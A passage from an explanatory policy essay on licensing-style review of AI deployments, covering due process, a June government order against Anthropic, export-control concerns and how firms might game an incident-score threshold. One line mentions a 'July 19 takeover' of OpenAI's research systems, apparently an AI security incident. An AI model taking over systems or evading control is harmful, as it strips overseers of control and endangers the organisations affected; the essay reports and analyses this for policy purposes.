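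Due process is a more serious concern. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order showed that the government has enormous power and no coherent framework for using it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Free speech law may add requirements. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

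Publishing the trigger would partly address this objection, because a company could see the rule in advance and contest how the regulator applied it. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. The regulator would still need a deadline for its decision, and the company would need a right of appeal, because a slow review can do nearly as much damage as a suspension if investors or customers treat it as a finding against the company.

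Companies would also try to keep their scores below the threshold. A developer could hide events or split one event into two smaller ones. For example, OpenAI treats the July 19 takeover of its research systems as a separate event, which lowers the intrusion's score. OpenAI may be right to separate them, but the regulator should decide. If a list of events triggered the review, a company might design its systems so that a dangerous event narrowly fails to match the wording. The NRC's entry for poorly understood events would cover such cases, but it would give officials more discretion.

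That discretion worries people who fear regulatory overreach. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government applied export controls selectively to a disfavored company without published criteria. In February 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without a published standard, it is hard to rule out that the June order was retaliation, though this history doesn't prove it.

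A score could make such a problem worse. An official who wanted to punish a company could pick unfavorable assumptions and present the result as science. Publishing the assumptions and using the same ones for every developer would make this harder. Even then, a new law would restrain officials only if it also limited the older powers they could use instead. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June letter could extend to many other AI products, so Congress would need to decide whether a license review replaces the powers used in that letter or adds to them.
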